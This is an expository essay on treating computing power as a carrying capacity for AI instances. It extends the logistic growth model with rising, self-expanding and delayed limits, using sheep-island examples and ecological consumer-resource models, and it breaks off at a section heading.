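# Computing power as a carrying capacity that AI growth itself expands

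## What does the logistic model assume about its limit?

The logistic model is the standard textbook account of a population that grows quickly at first and then levels off. Its two constants are a growth rate and a ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. Biologists have applied the model to fruit flies, flour beetles, sheep and people.

Every running copy of an AI model needs chips, so the available computing power limits how many copies can run at once. Companies build more computing power using revenue from AI and money from investors who expect more such revenue. Later, AI systems may do some of the building themselves. The population of AI systems can therefore help raise its own limit, which the ordinary logistic model can't represent because it treats the limit as constant.

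### The equation

The model is a single differential equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population size and t is time, so dN/dt is how fast the population changes. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the growth rate per member when the population is far below its limit. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size at which growth stops. The bracket reduces the growth rate per member as N rises. When N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially at rate r. The bracket equals one half when N is half of K, and zero when N equals K. Above K it is negative and the population shrinks.

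For a population that starts at N₀, the solution is

N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), with A = (K − N₀)/N₀

Suppose that 10 sheep arrive on an island where K is 1,000 and r is 1 per year. Then A is 99, and the formula gives these values:

| Year | Sheep | Growth rate per sheep (per year) | Sheep added per year at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 69 | 0.93 | 65 |
| 4 | 355 | 0.64 | 229 |
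| 5 | 600 | 0.40 | 240 |
| 6 | 803 | 0.20 | 158 |
| 8 | 968 | 0.03 | 31 |
| 10 | 996 | 0.004 | 4 |

For the first two years the curve is close to plain exponential growth, which would give 74 sheep in year 2 instead of 69. The flock grows fastest at half the ceiling, reaching 500 sheep after about 4.6 years and gaining 250 a year at that point. Growth then slows as the flock approaches the ceiling. By year 10 the logistic model gives 996 sheep, while exponential growth would give about 220,000.

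### A ceiling that stays put

The logistic model assumes that the carrying capacity, K, stays constant over time and does not depend on the population, N. Whether the flock has 10 sheep or 900, it neither strips the pasture nor improves it, so the island can still feed the same number. The model also assumes that the growth rate responds immediately to crowding, with no lag for lambs to mature or grass to regrow.

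Real populations break all of these conditions to some degree. Mallet's *The struggle for existence* (2012), a review of the model's history and uses, notes that delays can produce fluctuations, some of them chaotic, that the basic equation never shows. The equation also assumes that each added member lowers the growth rate by the same amount, and that members do best when they are fewest. In nature, members of a very sparse population may struggle to find mates or fend off predators. Close fits are rare outside some single-celled organisms. Mallet still defends the model as a first approximation, above all for populations that grow slowly and are already near equilibrium. The model is harder to defend when the ceiling keeps moving. Sayre's *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity* (2008) quotes the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who wrote in 1978, "When the possible value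 of K is continuously increasing, Verhulst's equation loses its value."

The equation also doesn't explain where K comes from. The curve would look the same whether food, nesting space or disease set the limit. Researchers usually estimate K from the data. The American biologist Raymond Pearl, who did most to popularise the model in the 1920s, first settled on the level at which the population was stable and then fitted a straight line to transformed counts to get r. This works for flies in a bottle that have already stopped multiplying, but it works badly for a young population, whose numbers contain very little information about K. If K on the island were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the flock in year 2 would be 73 sheep instead of 69, so a small counting error would hide a tenfold difference in the limit.

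Eugene Odum, whose 1953 textbook *Fundamentals of Ecology* taught the model to generations of students, warned in a passage that Sayre reproduces that many equations produce an S-shaped curve, and that a good fit is no evidence that the factors in the equation are the ones controlling the population.

### What K hides

Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who published the equation in 1838, did not write it with a K. In the original form the growth rate per member is

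(1/N)·dN/dt = r − αN

where α measures crowding. Tyre, in *Rethinking the logistic model*, gives the plain reading: r is growth without competition, and α is how much competition takes away from it. Growth stops when N reaches r/α, so K is just another name for r/α. On the sheep island α is 0.001. The two forms are algebraically the same and draw the same curve.

Mallet objects that the symbol K suggests a fixed stock of room or food that does not change with the growth rate. When the equation is derived from individual births and deaths, the equilibrium is a balance between the two, so it shifts when either rate changes.

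In Mallet's clearest case, birds compete for nest boxes, and K depends on their birth and death rates as well as on the number of boxes. Suppose there are 100 boxes, each bird produces 0.5 young a year, and adults die at a rate of 0.2 a year. Each young bird flies to a box at random and survives only if the box is empty. The population settles where surviving young exactly replace the adults that die, which happens when birds occupy a share (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 of the boxes, or 60 boxes. If harsher winters raise the death rate to 0.3, the equilibrium drops to 40 birds with the same 100 boxes.

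The K form can also give absurd answers. A population of 1,200 with a K of 1,000, in a place so poor that r is −0.1, should collapse, because it is over its limit and deaths would exceed births even without crowding. But the equation gives a growth rate of −0.1 × (1 − 1.2), or plus 2% a year, and the growth speeds up until the population is infinite. The statistician Edwin Bidwell Wilson used this flaw to mock Pearl in 1925, showing that the equation, when fitted to Canadian figures, predicted an infinite number of Canadians by 2012. In Verhulst's form, a negative r and crowding both push the population down.

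None of this makes the logistic equation wrong. As Mallet's note *Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form* concedes, it is "the same equation really", and using K works just as well for fitting a smooth curve to past counts. The problem arises when conditions change and the forecaster keeps K constant out of habit.

### A word from shipping

The phrase "carrying capacity" is about as old as the equation, but it was not applied to the equation until a century later. Verhulst called the ceiling the upper limit of the population. His equation was then forgotten until the 1920s, after Pearl and a colleague, Lowell Reed, had independently derived it again. According to Mallet, the version with K became the usual one through Pearl's 1930 textbook and the experiments of the Russian biologist Georgii Gause, who borrowed Pearl's fitting method. Odum then named K the carrying capacity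 in 1953.

The term "carrying capacity" came from shipping. The earliest use Sayre found in digitised archives is in an 1845 report by the US Secretary of State, on a change in the duties that the Republic of Texas charged on steamboats. Ports had long taxed ships by tonnage, which was calculated from the size of the hull. Steamers gave up much of their hold to boilers, fuel and fresh water, so a tax on the whole hull overcharged them. "Carrying capacity" meant the cargo a ship could actually take. Sayre allows that earlier uses may turn up, but the phrase's later history is well documented. Writers extended it to canals, railways and pipelines. In the 1880s they began to use it for the number of livestock that land could support, in New Zealand and Australia and soon in the American West.

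A single fixed number made sense for a ship, because somebody had designed the ship to carry that much. Sayre argues that the number became harder to defend as people applied it to systems that were larger, more variable and less under human control. Even land managers did not really treat carrying capacity as fixed. The US Forest Service reseeded pastures to raise their capacity. Aldo Leopold, who largely founded game management, advised managers in 1933 to find the shortage that held a population down and remedy it, after which some other shortage would take its place. Odum also told readers not to forecast a maximum population from the curve unless they were sure that the carrying capacity would stay largely unchanged.

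Computing power is more like the carrying capacity of a steamship than that of a pasture, because engineers design it and know roughly how much it can handle. Unlike a single ship's capacity, total computing power keeps growing as more machines are added.

### N and K for AI

For AI, let N be the number of running instances. A running instance is one copy of an AI model at work on a computer. In practice a rack of chips loads a model once and serves many streams of work side by side, and each stream counts here as one instance. The ceiling is then a simple ratio:

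K = (output the installed chips can produce per second) ÷ (output one instance needs per second)

AI output is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how fast the 3.4 million chips of Nvidia's two main Blackwell models sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. Epoch AI assumed that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing 20 billion by 35 gives a K of roughly 570 million instances at that minimum speed, if the chips do nothing else.

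So this K, unlike the one for sheep, has a known mechanism, but it is still partly empirical. Epoch AI first estimated about 640,000 tokens a second for a rack of 72 chips, based on the chips' specifications, then lowered the estimate to 400,000 after calibrating it against 111 test runs on real hardware.

By this ratio, doubling the number of chips of the same kind doubles K. Better software raises K without new chips. In one common technique, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, which Epoch AI estimates raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, partly because of software gains like this one and chips better suited to the work.

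K falls when each instance needs more computation. A model working through a long document or a large body of code has to read its stored record of all the earlier text each time it generates a token. When Epoch AI lengthened the requests from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, the output of the same chips dropped from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. That is enough for about 14 million instances at 35 tokens a second each, one fortieth of the earlier figure. A single "carrying capacity for AI" therefore means little unless the model and the kind of task are specified.

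K can be measured directly for a single machine. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on a system, adding more until responses become too slow. The largest number of sessions the system can sustain is its K for that kind of work.

Among other things, this analogy leaves out that AI instances, unlike sheep, are not roughly interchangeable. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The larger population might well get less done, but N doesn't show this because it only counts agents.

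Instances also multiply only when the owners of the chips decide to run more, and the owners have other uses for the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the computing power of the largest developers among research, training and inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Only inference adds to N in the sense used here. In 2024 most of OpenAI's computing power went to experiments, according to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. An owner may also leave chips idle because there are too few paying customers, and N then stops growing well below K. When an owner does want more instances and has free chips, starting them is much faster than raising lambs, so r for AI reflects demand and management more than any property of the AI model.

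## How does growth change when the limit rises?

Starting an AI instance takes far less time than building chips, so N can usually keep up with K, and changes in the population depend mostly on changes in K. The mathematics is simplest when K rises independently of N, as it would on the sheep island if a government kept paying to irrigate more land.

### A limit that rises at a steady rate

Let K grow exponentially at a rate g, while N still follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). The easiest quantity to track is the share of the capacity in use, u = N/K. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom, so

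(1/u)·du/dt = r(1 − u) − g = (r − g) − ru

This is Verhulst's original equation again, with r − g as the growth rate and r as the crowding term. The share u therefore follows an S-curve of its own and levels off where the right-hand side is zero:

N/K = 1 − g/r, if r is greater than g

From then on N grows at rate g, the same rate as its capacity. If r is smaller than g, the right-hand side is always negative and u shrinks towards zero. The population then grows at its own rate r and falls further behind its limit.

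Suppose K grows 2.6 times a year, the rate that Li reports for raw computing power. Then g is ln 2.6, or 0.96 per year. If the number of copies could double every week, r would be 52 × ln 2, or about 36 per year, and N/K would settle at about 0.97. Slower copying gives these results:

| Time for N to double when far below K | r (per year) | N/K in the long run | Growth of N in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
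| 1 week | 36 | 0.97 | 2.6 times a year |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 0.89 | 2.6 times a year |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 0.31 | 2.6 times a year |
| 1 year | 0.7 | falls towards 0 | 2 times a year |

The capacity K doubles about every 8.7 months, and any shorter doubling time for the population N leads to the same long-run growth. Faster copying only narrows the gap between N and K. With weekly doubling, the population today is about equal to the capacity ten days ago.

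In an ordinary logistic model, a population at 97% of its limit has almost stopped growing. When the limit is rising, a population at 97% of it also grows at only about 3% of its unconstrained rate, r. But if r is fast enough to double the population every week, 3% of r still multiplies it by 2.6 in a year.

Richerson and Boyd, in *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, apply the same reasoning to people. They argue that a population's long-run growth normally depends on how fast technology raises K, because people can fill new capacity faster than inventors create it. They treat spare capacity per person, (K − N)/N, as a measure of prosperity. When K grows at a steady rate g, this ratio equals g/(r − g), so spare capacity is large only if g is close to r or above it. For AI, the same ratio measures idle chips. It is under 3% if r allows doubling every week and more than 200% if r allows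 doubling only every six months.

K doesn't have to grow exponentially for this to work. Shepherd and Stojkov (2007), in *The logistic population model with slowly varying carrying capacity*, show that if K changes slowly compared with the population, N settles close to K − K′/r, where K′ is K's rate of change, so the population stays a little below a rising limit and a little above a falling one. Their approximation closely matched numerical solutions for limits that rose along an S-curve and limits that rose and fell with the seasons.

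There is also an exact solution for any K(t), which Lopez, Morin and Suslov (2010), in *Logistic Models with Time-Dependent Coefficients and Some of Their Applications*, obtain by working with 1/N instead of N. For constant r it is

1/N(t) = e^(−rt) · [1/N(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (r/K(s))·e^(rs) ds]

The integral averages 1/K over the past, with recent values counting most. Putting in an exponential K gives exactly 1 − g/r. Because the integral averages 1/K, low values of K count more than high ones. If the number of sheep the island could feed alternated monthly between 500 and 1,500, and r were 1 per year, the flock would hover near 750, below the simple average of 1,000.

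A moving K also makes the model much easier to fit to data, perhaps too easy. Karim, Bhagat and Bhowmick (2021), in *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters*, show that letting a parameter drift over time can turn one growth equation into another. The logistic equation is an extreme case. If K(t) is set to N/(1 − N′/(rN)), where N′ is the rate of change of N, the equation perfectly matches any smooth record of N that never grows faster than r, whatever process produced it. So a rising K explains something only if the forecaster measures it separately or ties it to a rule with few free constants.

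### A limit that follows an S-curve

One such rule makes K itself follow an S-curve. According to Karim and colleagues, Turner and others wrote the first explicit formula of this kind in 1969 and applied it to the population of the United States. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, explained the S-curve by the spread of technology. People invent something that raises the limit, and the invention spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of places to spread.

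Suppose the sheep island can feed 1,000 sheep until farmers begin to sow a better grass, which eventually raises the number to 3,000:

K(t) = 1,000 + 2,000/(1 + e^(−0.5(t − 25)))

Ten sheep arrive in year 0 and r is 1 per year, as before. By year 12 the flock has levelled off at about 1,000, and it barely changes for several years. The grass then spreads, so that in year 25 the island can feed 2,000 sheep and holds about 1,750. By year 35 there are about 2,980. A forecaster who fitted an ordinary logistic curve in year 15 would match the data very well but underestimate the eventual limit by a factor of three.

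Meyer and Ausubel found this pattern of two growth pulses, separated by one change of limit, in the populations of England and Japan. Two cases are not many, and a curve with a second pulse has extra constants that help it fit the data. The curve's usefulness for forecasting depends on knowing about the next pulse before it starts, and past population counts don't provide that information.

For AI, the capacity's own S-curve would level off at an outer limit, such as the supply of electricity or chips. If copying is fast, the curve for N is nearly the same as the curve for K, a few days later. A slowdown in N would then show that capacity was being built more slowly, and would provide almost no information about r.

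### A population that raises its own limit

Now let N affect K. The simplest rule is a straight line:

K = A + bN

A is the capacity that would exist without any help from the population. The return factor, b, is the capacity that each running instance causes to exist. For the moment that capacity appears immediately. The logistic equation becomes

dN/dt = rN · (A + (b − 1)N)/(A + bN)

and its behaviour depends on whether b is below, at or above 1.

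If b is below 1, growth stops when N = A + bN, which gives a ceiling of A/(1 − b). The original capacity A supports instances that add bA of capacity, which supports more instances that add b²A, and so on, and these shrinking additions bring the total to A/(1 − b). The ceiling is twice A when b is 0.5, five times A at 0.8 and ten times A at 0.9. When b is near 1, a small error in b makes a very large error in the ceiling.

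If b is exactly 1, dN/dt = rN·A/(A + N), which approaches rA as N grows. The population keeps growing forever, but its growth becomes close to linear. On the sheep island, with A at 1,000 and r at 1 per year, it would eventually add about 1,000 sheep a year.

If b is above 1, each instance adds enough capacity for more than one instance. Once N is large compared with A, the growth rate per member approaches r(1 − 1/b), and growth becomes exponential. If b is 2, this rate is half of r.

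As with a fixed K, these cases look alike in early data, because a small population grows at nearly r whatever the value of b. For AI, b depends on how much capacity each instance pays for or builds.

### The building delay

With weekly doubling and b at 2, the exponential case gives AI a growth rate of 18 per year, which would multiply the population by about 66 million every year. This result is absurd because the rule K = A + bN adds new capacity as soon as an instance starts running, while data centres take much longer to build.

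Let τ be the building delay, the time from the decision to build capacity to its first use. Capacity today then depends on the population one delay ago:

K(t) = A + bN(t − τ)

If copying is very fast, the instances fill new capacity almost as soon as it opens, so N(t) is nearly equal to K(t), and

N(t) = A + bN(t − τ)

When b is above 1 and N is large, A hardly matters, and the population multiplies by b once every delay. For exponential growth at rate λ, this means e^(λτ) = b, so

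λ = ln(b)/τ

With b at 2 and τ at 1.5 years, λ is 0.46 per year, and capacity grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This estimate leaves out the copying rate r. Including weekly doubling in the full equation lowers the yearly factor only slightly, from 1.59 to 1.57. Halving the delay to nine months would raise it to about 2.5, exactly as much as raising b from 2 to 4 would.

The delay also slows the approach to a ceiling. When b is below 1, the gap between N and A/(1 − b) is multiplied by b over each delay period. If b is 0.9 and the delay is 1.5 years, closing half the gap takes about ten years. An observer during that decade would see capacity and population growing together, even though the feedback was too weak to sustain growth.

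Delay can also leave builders with too much capacity. Suppose companies try to have enough chips ready for the demand they expect in 1.5 years, and they expect demand to keep growing by a factor of 2.6 each year. They must then plan for 2.6^1.5, or about 4.2, times the capacity they need today. If demand stops growing tomorrow and they can't cancel their orders, in 18 months they will have about 4.2 times the capacity they need. In this example the limit overshoots the population, rather than the reverse, because the builders ordered chips before they knew demand would stall.

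### Capacity that wears out

Chips don't last for ever, and money for new ones comes from outside investors as well as from customers. A stock equation can include both:

dK/dt = I + sN − δK

I is the capacity that outside funding adds each year. Each running instance causes s units of capacity to be added per year, and the wear-out rate, δ, is the share of capacity lost each year as chips fail or are retired. If the instances fill the available capacity, N can stand in for K, and the equation reduces to

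dK/dt = I + (s − δ)K

The threshold is s = δ. When s is below δ, the stock settles at I/(δ − s). When s equals δ, the stock grows by a constant I each year. When s is above δ, the stock grows exponentially at a rate that approaches s − δ, and it would keep growing even if outside funding stopped.

A unit of capacity lasts 1/δ years on average, so it adds s/δ units over its life. This ratio is another form of the return factor and must exceed 1. If δ is 0.2 per year, the average life is five years, and every year each instance must add more than a fifth of the capacity it occupies.

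Suppose s is only 0.1, δ is 0.2, and outside funding adds a million units a year. The stock settles at 10 million units, half of which the instances have paid for. If the outside funding then stops, the stock halves about every seven years. At the same rate of wear, the fourfold surplus in the earlier example would also take about seven years to disappear if nobody bought replacements.

Idle chips raise the threshold. If instances fill only half of the capacity, each instance has to support two units of capacity, so s must exceed 2δ.

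Growth in K alone isn't enough to tell which term is causing it. If investors raise I by the same percentage every year, K can grow exponentially even when s is zero. This growth looks the same as growth driven by s until investors stop raising I.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

The term sN assumes that the millionth instance adds as much capacity as the first. It may add less, if builders have already used the best sites and instances already serve the best-paying customers. It may add more, if instances make each other more productive or if larger factories produce cheaper chips. Replacing sN by s·N^θ covers all of these cases. With no outside funding and full use of capacity,

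dK/dt = sK^θ − δK

K is measured in multiples of the starting stock, so it begins at 1. The substitution v = K^(1 − θ) turns this into a linear equation, dv/dt = (1 − θ)(s − δv), which has an exact solution.

If θ is below 1, additions grow more slowly than losses, and the stock saturates at (s/δ)^(1/(1 − θ)). If θ equals 1, growth is exponential whenever s exceeds δ. If θ is above 1, additions grow faster than losses, and a stock that starts above a threshold becomes infinite at a definite date. A stock that starts below the threshold shrinks away. With s at 1 per year and δ at 0.2, the stock develops as follows:

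| θ | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 67 | 337 | 3,125 |
| 1 | 55 | 2,981 | 8.9 million | no limit |
| 1.2 | 51,000 | – | – | infinite after 5.6 years |

All four stocks start out growing at the same rate, 0.8 per year. The first two have diminishing returns and a finite ceiling, but increasing θ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises that ceiling from 25 to 3,125 times the starting stock. At θ = 0.9 it would be nearly 10 million times. So even if returns diminish and growth eventually levels off, the stock can still expand enormously first. The expansion would also take a long time. At θ = 0.8, the stock has reached only about 2% of its final size in year 10, when it is still growing at 0.23 per year.

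### Cohen's equations

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, proposed the best-known model of a human population that changes its own carrying capacity, in the journal *Science* in 1995. Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, a university worksheet on that article, restates Cohen's two equations, in which P is the population:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c · dP/dt

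Cohen named the constant c after the French philosopher Condorcet. It is the capacity that each additional person adds, so it corresponds to b without a delay. If c is 0.5, every two additional people raise the capacity by one.

The second equation says that K always changes by c times the change in P. It follows that K = K₀ + c(P − P₀), where K₀ and P₀ are the starting values. Putting this into the first equation gives

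dP/dt = rP · [(K₀ − cP₀) + (c − 1)P]

When c is below 1, this is an ordinary logistic equation with a ceiling of P₀ + (K₀ − P₀)/(1 − c), so the feedback multiplies only the initial spare room. When c equals 1, the second term in the bracket vanishes and growth is exponential. When c is above 1, the equation has a positive P² term, and any population below its limit becomes infinite in finite time.

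Each of the upper two cases is therefore one step more explosive than in the model with K = A + bN:

| Capacity created by each added member | Verhulst's form, N(1 − N/K) | Cohen's form, P(K − P) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | levels off | levels off |
| Exactly 1 | straight line | exponential |
| More than 1 | exponential | infinite in finite time |

Verhulst's and Cohen's forms behave differently when K rises because only Verhulst's divides by K. In his form, growth per member is r(1 − N/K), which depends on the share of capacity that is free, so it can never exceed r. In Cohen's, it is r(K − P), which depends on the absolute amount of free capacity. If the population and K both double, growth per member stays the same in Verhulst's form and doubles in Cohen's. Miller remarks that leaving out the division makes no qualitative difference. That is true while K is constant, because r can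 absorb the factor 1/K, but not once K can grow.

In a simple example, an island starts with 100 sheep and can always feed twice as many as it holds. In Cohen's form, with r at 0.001 per sheep per year, the flock grows at 10% a year at first and follows 100/(1 − t/10). It reaches 200 sheep in year 5, 1,000 in year 9 and infinity in year 10. In Verhulst's form, with r at 0.2 per year, growth stays at 10% a year because half of the capacity is always free, and there are 272 sheep in year 10. Sheep can't breed faster just because there is more empty pasture, so Verhulst's form is safer when K may grow a great deal.

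Cohen also gave a version in which c falls as the population rises, with c = L/P. The constant L is the population size at which one more person adds exactly one unit of capacity. Below L each person adds more than that, and above L each adds less. The equation for capacity becomes

dK/dt = (L/P) · dP/dt, so K = K₀ + L·ln(P/P₀)

A logarithm grows more slowly than a straight line, so P must eventually catch up with K, and growth stops. *We've Seen Our Carrying Capacity … And It Is Us* (2014) describes L as the limit on economies of scale. In the model, growth can be faster than exponential for a long time, and this period ends without any change in the model's rules. Growth per person is highest when P equals L and falls after that. In human history, the period when a larger population meant faster growth ended in the 1950s, according to Bradshaw (2026).

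Miller's worksheet starts with a population of 0.252 billion, a capacity of 0.252789 billion and an L of 3.7 billion. With these values, the population would level off at about 15.5 billion, some 60 times its starting size. Spare capacity at the start was only 0.3%, but this was enough because each person at that stage added capacity for nearly 15 others.

A building delay rules out the infinities, both in Cohen's form and in the stock equation with θ above 1. Over any period shorter than the delay τ, new capacity depends only on the population's size before the period began. That size is finite, so capacity is finite too, and the same reasoning applies to each later period. Growth can still accelerate from one period to the next until it reaches an outer limit.

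### Steps, oscillations and crashes

In *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009) worked out what happens when K(t) = A + bN(t − τ) and copying happens at a finite rate. They combined a stability analysis with numerical solutions for every range of b and τ, including negative b, which represents populations that damage their environment.

When b is positive, the population climbs in steps, each lasting about as long as the delay. It fills the existing capacity, levels off, and grows again when the capacity created by its previous rise becomes available. If b is between 0 and 1, the steps become smaller and the population approaches A/(1 − b), from below or, if it started too high, from above. If b is above 1, the steps become larger and growth is exponential on average.

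The steps are sharp partly because the model holds the population constant before time zero and then lets it grow. AI companies have many building projects under way at once, each at a different stage, so new capacity arrives fairly steadily. A population that has already been growing smoothly can keep growing smoothly at the rate ln(b)/τ.

A positive b never makes the population overshoot in this model, however long the delay. The better-known route from delay to overshoot is an equation by Hutchinson, who kept K constant and let the growth rate respond late to crowding:

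dN/dt = rN(t) · (1 − N(t − τ)/K)

In Hutchinson's equation, a population can keep growing after it passes K because its growth depends on how crowded it was some time ago. The size of this effect depends on rτ, the growth rate multiplied by the delay. Lecture slides from UNBC, a Canadian university, give 0.368 as the largest value at which the population still approaches K smoothly. Between 0.368 and about 1.57, it overshoots and swings around K before settling, and above 1.57 the swings never die out. If AI copies doubled weekly and responded to crowding 1.5 years late, rτ would be 54. But each copy needs a chip to run, so crowding limits N immediately, and only the supply of new chips is delayed. The equation therefore fits AI copies less well than it fits sheep that starve a season after overgrazing.

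The delayed capacity of Yukalov and colleagues produces oscillations when b is negative. When growth is very fast, the population follows N(t) = A + bN(t − τ), so a population above the balance point falls below it one delay later, and one below it rises above it. For example, if A is 1,500 and b is −0.5, the balance point is 1,000, and a population that starts at 1,100 goes to 950, 1,025, 988 and 1,006 after successive delays. Each deviation is half the previous one, so the population settles towards 1,000.

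If A is 3,000 and b is −2, the balance point is the same, but the population goes from 1,100 to 800, 1,400, 200 and 2,600, and by the next delay the capacity has fallen below zero. A large population reduces the capacity left for later ones, the small population that follows lets the capacity recover, and the recovery allows an even larger population.

Slower growth can prevent this. Yukalov and colleagues found that for b below −1 the outcome depends on a critical delay,

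τ₀ = arccos(1/b)/√(b² − 1)

in units of 1/r. If the delay is shorter than τ₀, the population oscillates and settles. At exactly τ₀ it oscillates for ever. If the delay is longer, the swings widen until the population reaches zero at a definite time, which they call finite-time death. For b = −2 the critical delay is 1.2, or 1.2 years for sheep with r at 1 per year. For b = −4 it is just under half a year.

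They also describe runaway booms, but the case for these is weaker. If earlier damage has already made K negative, the crowding term −rN²/K becomes positive, and more crowding means faster growth. If the delay is longer than ln(1 − K₀/N₀), again in units of 1/r, the population becomes infinite at that time. Wilson's infinite Canadian population came from a similar flaw. In their first paper, they interpreted the infinity as a sign that the system was about to change to another regime. In *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012) reinterpreted it as a boom driven by leverage and followed by a crash. The equation produces only the boom, and the crash is their interpretation of what must follow. Finite-time death needs no such interpretation, because it can begin with a positive capacity and a population close to its balance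 point.

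## How do ecologists model populations that use up or build their own resources?

The rule K = A + bN ties the carrying capacity directly to the population and leaves out the resources that link them, such as the grass that sheep eat or the ponds that beavers make. Other ecological models include these resources by tracking a population together with either its food or the habitat it builds.

### Where K comes from

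The American ecologist Robert MacArthur published the classic consumer-resource model in 1969. A model of this kind follows a population and the resource it lives on as two linked quantities. Faul, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model*, restate MacArthur's version for many species and many resources. For one flock and one pasture it comes down to two equations:

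dR/dt = qR(1 − R/M) − fRN

dN/dt = N(wfR − m)

R is the amount of grass and N is the number of sheep. Ungrazed grass follows a logistic curve with growth rate q and ceiling M. Each sheep eats a share f of the standing grass per year, each tonne eaten produces w new sheep, and sheep die at rate m.

MacArthur then assumed that the resource adjusts much faster than its consumers. At any moment, the grass has already reached the level where regrowth equals grazing. Setting dR/dt to zero gives

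R = M(1 − fN/q)

so each extra sheep lowers the standing grass by the same amount. Putting this into the sheep equation gives

dN/dt = N[(wfM − m) − (wf²M/q)·N]

This is Verhulst's r − αN again, with r = wfM − m. Growth stops at r/α, which is

K = (q/f) · (1 − m/(wfM))

K is now a result of regrowth, grazing and deaths. Suppose that the full pasture holds 100 tonnes and that sparse grass can double in three weeks, which makes q about 12 per year. Each sheep eats 1% of the standing grass a year, each tonne eaten produces 1.2 sheep, and sheep die at a rate of 0.2 a year. Then r is 1 per year and K is 1,000, the values for the sheep island so far. Changing one thing at a time gives:

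| Change | r (per year) | K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Grass regrows twice as fast | 1 | 2,000 |
| Full pasture holds twice as much grass | 2.2 | 1,100 |
| Sheep die twice as fast | 0.8 | 800 |
| Each sheep grazes twice as hard | 2.2 | 550 |

Doubling the grass on the full pasture barely raises the carrying capacity, K, because a flock at its limit lives on regrowth. Sheep that eat more multiply faster at first but end up with a lower K, because they keep the grass too short to grow much.

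The shortcut fails if the sheep can finish the grass. Above 1,200 sheep, the formula for R gives a negative amount of grass, when in fact there would be none. *Direct competition results from strong competiton for limited resource* (2012) shows that MacArthur's step is valid only if the resource never runs out. With 2,000 sheep on the island, the logistic equation has the flock shrinking at a per-capita rate of 1 per year, five times the rate at which sheep in this model die when they have nothing to eat.

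Grass grows from grass, but many resources come from outside. For resources that are not alive, *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) gives a different equation, with a steady supply μ and a loss rate ν:

dR/dt = μ − νR − fRN

Suppose farmers ship hay to a barren island and unused hay slowly rots. If the hay store also adjusts quickly, the flock levels off at K = wμ/m − ν/f. For the same sheep as before, K is six sheep per tonne shipped per year, minus a correction for the hay that rots. Hungrier sheep no longer lower K, because eating faster doesn't shrink the next delivery. The growth rate per sheep now falls along a curve rather than a straight line as the flock grows, so the population's growth isn't exactly logistic.

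### A resource that never comes back

In 1911, people released 25 reindeer on St Paul Island, off Alaska. The herd grew to 2,046 and then collapsed. Huzimura and Matsuyama (1999), in *A Mathematical Model with Modified Logistic Approach for Singly-Peaked Population Processes*, explained the collapse by the loss of lichen, the reindeer's main winter food. Grazed lichen may take 15 or 20 years to recover, so they left regrowth out altogether:

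dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), with K = kX

dX/dt = −aN

X is the remaining stock of food, k is the number of animals each tonne can support, and a is the amount one animal eats in a year. The carrying capacity, K, starts at k times the original stock and can only fall. The herd grows until it reaches the falling K, then stays above it.

They set the constant a at 1.64 tonnes, based on how much lichen a caribou eats in a day, and fitted the other constants to the counts. For St Paul, this gave an original stock of 37,000 tonnes of lichen and a starting K of about 4,100 reindeer. On the fitted curve, the herd peaks after 28 years, when it has eaten 63% of the lichen. An ordinary logistic forecast made in the first two decades would not have predicted this.

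The model reproduces the shape of the population curve but underestimates the peak. It puts the St Paul peak at about 1,500, a quarter below the real one, and its peaks for two other deer herds are 18% and 28% too low. The herd counts also can't determine how much food there was, because doubling a and the original stock while halving k produces exactly the same curve. The fit gives St Paul more than eight times as much food as neighbouring St George, an island of nearly the same size. Huzimura and Matsuyama suggest that St Paul was more fertile, but they had no separate measurement of the lichen.

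Their model does change how to read the peak of 2,046 reindeer. An estimate based on 33 acres of grazing per reindeer had put the island's carrying capacity at 800, which would make that peak a huge overshoot. Huzimura and Matsuyama argue that the island never had a fixed capacity, and that the herd stayed below the initial one. Some animals do more lasting damage. *Gompertz and Verhulst frameworks for growth and decay description* (2011) mentions deer and goats that overgraze until the soil erodes, which lowers the limit for later generations too.

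An AI instance uses up chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) but not the chip itself. Installed chips can supply about as many chip-hours next week however busy they are this week, and nobody can store unused hours. Chip-hours are therefore more like shipped hay than lichen, because running a data centre at full capacity doesn't reduce later supply as overgrazing does. K for AI can still fall if owners stop replacing worn-out chips, but that depends little on how many instances have run before.

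### Inherited surroundings

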